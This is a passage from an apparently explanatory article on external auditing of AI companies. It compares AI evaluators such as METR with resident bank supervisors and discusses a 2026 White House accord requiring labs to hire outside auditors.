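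A fund could also end up serving the companies that pay into it if they ran it. The United States avoided this problem when it created a board to oversee company auditors in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Public companies must pay the board's costs, but they don't choose its members.

Amodei's comparison with banking suggests a stronger remedy. Officials from the Federal Reserve and other agencies work at the largest American banks year-round. They can demand records and order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't send them away. Gyges objects that METR has nothing like this authority and calls the comparison a "malicious lie". The accusation is harsh, since Amodei cited bank supervisors only as a precedent for people working alongside employees, but Gyges is right about the difference in power.

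Banks seem to behave differently when supervisors are watching. In 1983, the agency that supervised savings banks in several southern states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff quit rather than move. Those banks then faced far fewer examinations. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in a 2021 study that they took more risks than similar banks elsewhere and failed more often.

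It also matters whom a supervisor answers to. In the United States, state and federal officials take turns examining many of the same banks. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal officials downgraded banks almost twice as often as state officials did, although both used the same rating scale. State officials may be more lenient because they worry more about the local economy, or because they have less money and expertise.

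Even government supervisors can grow too close to the companies they watch. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what its supervisors had missed before the financial crisis. Beim reported that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up to their own managers. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs, concluded that the firm had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 but denied that the dismissal was connected to her finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds.

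| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Who can end the access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's conclusions, after any redactions |
| **Accenture at Anthropic** | Anthropic | Anthropic | No standard yet |
| **Evaluators from a pooled fund** | All the companies together | The company, unless a law or contract prevents it | Whatever the fund's rules require |
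| **Government supervisors, as in banking** | The government, or fees that companies must pay | Only the government | Usually very little |

Resident supervisors would contribute the least to public debate, because American law keeps most of what bank supervisors find confidential. Supervisors in a lab could order it to delay a release, which no evaluator can do now, but other scientists might never see the evidence. A country could have both officials with the power to refuse a release and independent evaluators who are free to publish.

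### The White House Accord

Anthropic describes the Accord as a pledge to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators", which could mean a permanent team with access to everything or a consultant on a short contract. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026.

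The deadline will probably change least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which can argue that they already comply. It could matter more at Meta and SpaceX, which have no known equivalent of OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust. Meta has worked with METR on a pilot risk assessment, but regular audits would give outsiders more chances to ask how each company decides that a model is safe.

The companies will choose and pay these auditors, much as the Gujarat factories chose and paid theirs. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can look for another auditor. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors have to be in place, so the first contracts may not specify what the auditors are supposed to check.

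Six companies will also be looking for auditors in a field with few qualified people. METR already works inside two of them and would be a natural choice for others. But if most of the industry relies on the same few dozen people, their blind spots will affect every company they work with.
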